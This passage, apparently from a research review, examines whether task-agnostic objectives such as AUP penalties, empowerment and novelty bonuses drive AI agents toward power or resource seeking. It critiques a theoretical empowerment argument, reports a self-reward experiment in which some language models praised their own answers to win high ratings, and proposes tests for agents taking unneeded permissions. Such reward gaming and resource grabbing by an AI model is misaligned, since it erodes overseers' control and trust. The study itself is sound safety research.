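| Create grey cells, with more green cells nearby | Lower | 63% |
| Create grey cells while yellow cells appear at random | 111% | 39% |
| Remove red cells | Similar | About 75% |

AUP reduced side effects on all four tasks, but only slightly on the last. Turner chose AUP's settings using the easy task, where the reduction was largest.

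The auxiliary reward in these tests wasn't purely random, because the network had learned which differences between screens were common. Turner also tried a random projection, which turns a shrunken version of each screen into a number without any learning. It gave no advantage over PPO in removing red cells, and it did worse than the learned version on the first two tasks in the table. The dissertation contradicts itself about the task with yellow cells, describing the results as extremely poor but also as matching the learned version's task reward with 48 per cent fewer side effects than PPO. Random rewards work well in the grid worlds, but the evidence from SafeLife is mixed.

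A large penalty can also stop the agent from doing anything useful. As Turner increased λ, the agent eventually stopped moving altogether.

On two tasks, AUP reached PPO's final reward about when PPO did, even though it spent its first 1.1 million steps preparing the auxiliary reward. Turner suggests that the penalty may be a form of shaping that helps the agent learn. The experiments didn't test this explanation, but the result is a reason to doubt that a task-agnostic objective must increase an agent's control to speed up learning. SafeLife scores only damage to green cells, so its results don't show whether AUP agents also acquire fewer resources.

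### An argument about universal agents

According to a theoretical argument from 2025, ideal agents seek control even when their objective doesn't mention it. The argument concerns AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent that considers every computable environment and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI can't be run because it would need unlimited computation. A variant called Self-AIXI learns to predict its own actions instead of searching through every possible plan.

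Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, argue that such agents maximise a form of empowerment as they learn. In simplified form, their quantity is

variational empowerment = empowerment − D,

where D is the total divergence between the optimal policy and the agent's prediction of its own actions over the steps it considers. As Self-AIXI learns, its predictions approach the optimal policy and D falls to zero. Hayashi and Takahashi conclude that learning maximises variational empowerment and gives the agent a drive to keep its options open, in addition to any instrumental reason for doing so.

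But reducing D doesn't increase the first term. Suppose an agent is in a room with no exits, where its empowerment is 0 and D is 0.5 bits, so its variational empowerment is −0.5 bits. Learning raises this to 0, but the agent still can't leave. In a hub with 1.58 bits of empowerment, the same learning would raise variational empowerment from 1.08 to 1.58 bits. In both cases, variational empowerment rises to match true empowerment, but the agent gains no control. Showing that the agent seeks power would require showing that it moves from the closed room to the hub.

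The divergence affects Self-AIXI's choices only if the designer gives it a positive weight. The weight is zero in the original version, so the term that Hayashi and Takahashi reinterpret is absent.

Hayashi and Takahashi also describe an agent that must choose between a region with many options and one with few, where both offer the same short-term reward. An agent that seeks empowerment prefers the region with many options, while one that maximizes only reward might be indifferent. But calling the agent empowerment-seeking assumes the drive they want to establish. AIXI also isn't indifferent when the extra options could lead to higher rewards later, because it plans for those rewards, so the familiar instrumental explanation is enough for this case. They present no experiments, so the argument rests entirely on how they interpret the mathematics.

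### Language models that choose their own rewards

A language model usually trains on text or questions, with no rooms to enter or tools to pick up. Researchers could look for a general push by letting many copies of a model choose their own rewards and seeing whether they develop in the same direction.

In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) tried something like this in October with Qwen3.5-2B, a small chat model. The model answered 2,400 prompts, mostly questions about itself, AI risk and moral dilemmas. After each answer, it gave itself a reward from 0 to 9 without any criteria, and Zhong used GRPO to train it on that number. In half of the 60 runs, Zhong asked the model to grade its answer. In the other half, Zhong told it that it was in training and could use the reward to shape itself.

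All 60 runs ended up somewhat different. Some models claimed to have human-like feelings, some professed love for the universe, and one kind became a Party loyalist. Others produced strings of hyphenated words or praised their own answers to get a high rating. Before training, the model always identified itself as Qwen3.5. Afterwards, runs claimed identities ranging from Llama-3 to the Guardian Angel of China.

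GRPO could amplify small accidental differences between runs. If 15 of 16 answers receive a 9 and one receives an 8, standard GRPO gives the 8 an advantage of −3.87 and each of the others 0.26. The model's ratings were often high to begin with, so a one-point difference could have had a large effect on what it learned.

The experiment showed no sign of a single persona that all self-chosen rewards produce, but it provides almost no evidence about whether models seek resources, because the models only wrote answers and had nothing to acquire. Their self-descriptions are also hard to interpret, since many of the models came to answer "yes" to almost any question. Zhong calls the experiment a toy project and didn't test how most of the design choices affected the results. A larger model with access to money, files or computing power could behave differently.

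### Whether a push outlasts the bonus

A novelty bonus might teach an agent to collect tools. If a designer then removes the bonus and continues training on the task, the task reward will correct this behavior only where it affects the agent's return.

For example, an agent might have two equally long routes to its goal and have learned during exploration to take the one past a tool shed 90 per cent of the time. Both routes now give the same return, so the task reward does not correct this habit, and it can remain. PPO often includes a term that encourages random actions, which would gradually bring the agent closer to taking each route half the time. If the route past the shed is one step longer, a discount factor of 0.99 makes it worth only 1 per cent less, so the task reward may correct the habit slowly.

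An agent could therefore keep visiting the shed long after it stopped being rewarded for doing so. This might only be a habit of turning left at a certain corner. Researchers could test this by moving the tools somewhere else. An agent with a habit would still turn left, while one that had learned to look for tools would go to the new place once it could see them.

They could also lengthen the detour and record when the agent stops making it. With the same discount factor, a detour of 10 steps lowers the return by about 10 per cent, and one of 50 steps lowers it by about 39 per cent. The longer the detour the agent accepts for tools it doesn't need, the stronger the push toward general resources. The tools would have to be familiar, so that curiosity couldn't explain the visits. Training another group of agents on the task reward alone, until they reached the same score, would show how much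 tool-collecting the task produces without a bonus.

Researchers could compare several objectives in the same environment. Agents trained on novelty should collect familiar tools less often even before the bonus ends, whereas agents trained on empowerment should keep collecting tools that increase their control. If both groups collect the same number of tools after further training on the task, the objectives' different effects on tool collection haven't lasted.

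Some recent methods could extend such tests to language models. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure how strongly different training pressures make a trait more or less common. Researchers could apply it to an agent's tendency to take access rights or computing power that its task doesn't require, and estimate how much of any increase came from a task-agnostic bonus and how much from the task reward.

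Another approach is to compare saved versions of a model from different stages of training. In December 2026, vigji's *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* did this to look for a different lasting preference. It used a method developed by Apollo Research and OpenAI, which trains a model on artificial documents about what its grader likes and what another authority likes, such as users or the law, then tests which of them the model tries to please. Apollo Research and OpenAI had reported that reinforcement learning affected this choice, but vigji couldn't reproduce the effect in the open model Olmo 3.

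Researchers could test whether a task-agnostic bonus pushes a model towards general resources by saving the model before the bonus begins, when it ends, and after a long period of training on the task alone. They could then give each version the same jobs and offer it the same unnecessary permissions. If the bonus had a lasting effect, the second version would take more of these permissions than the first, and the third would still take more than a model trained only on the task.
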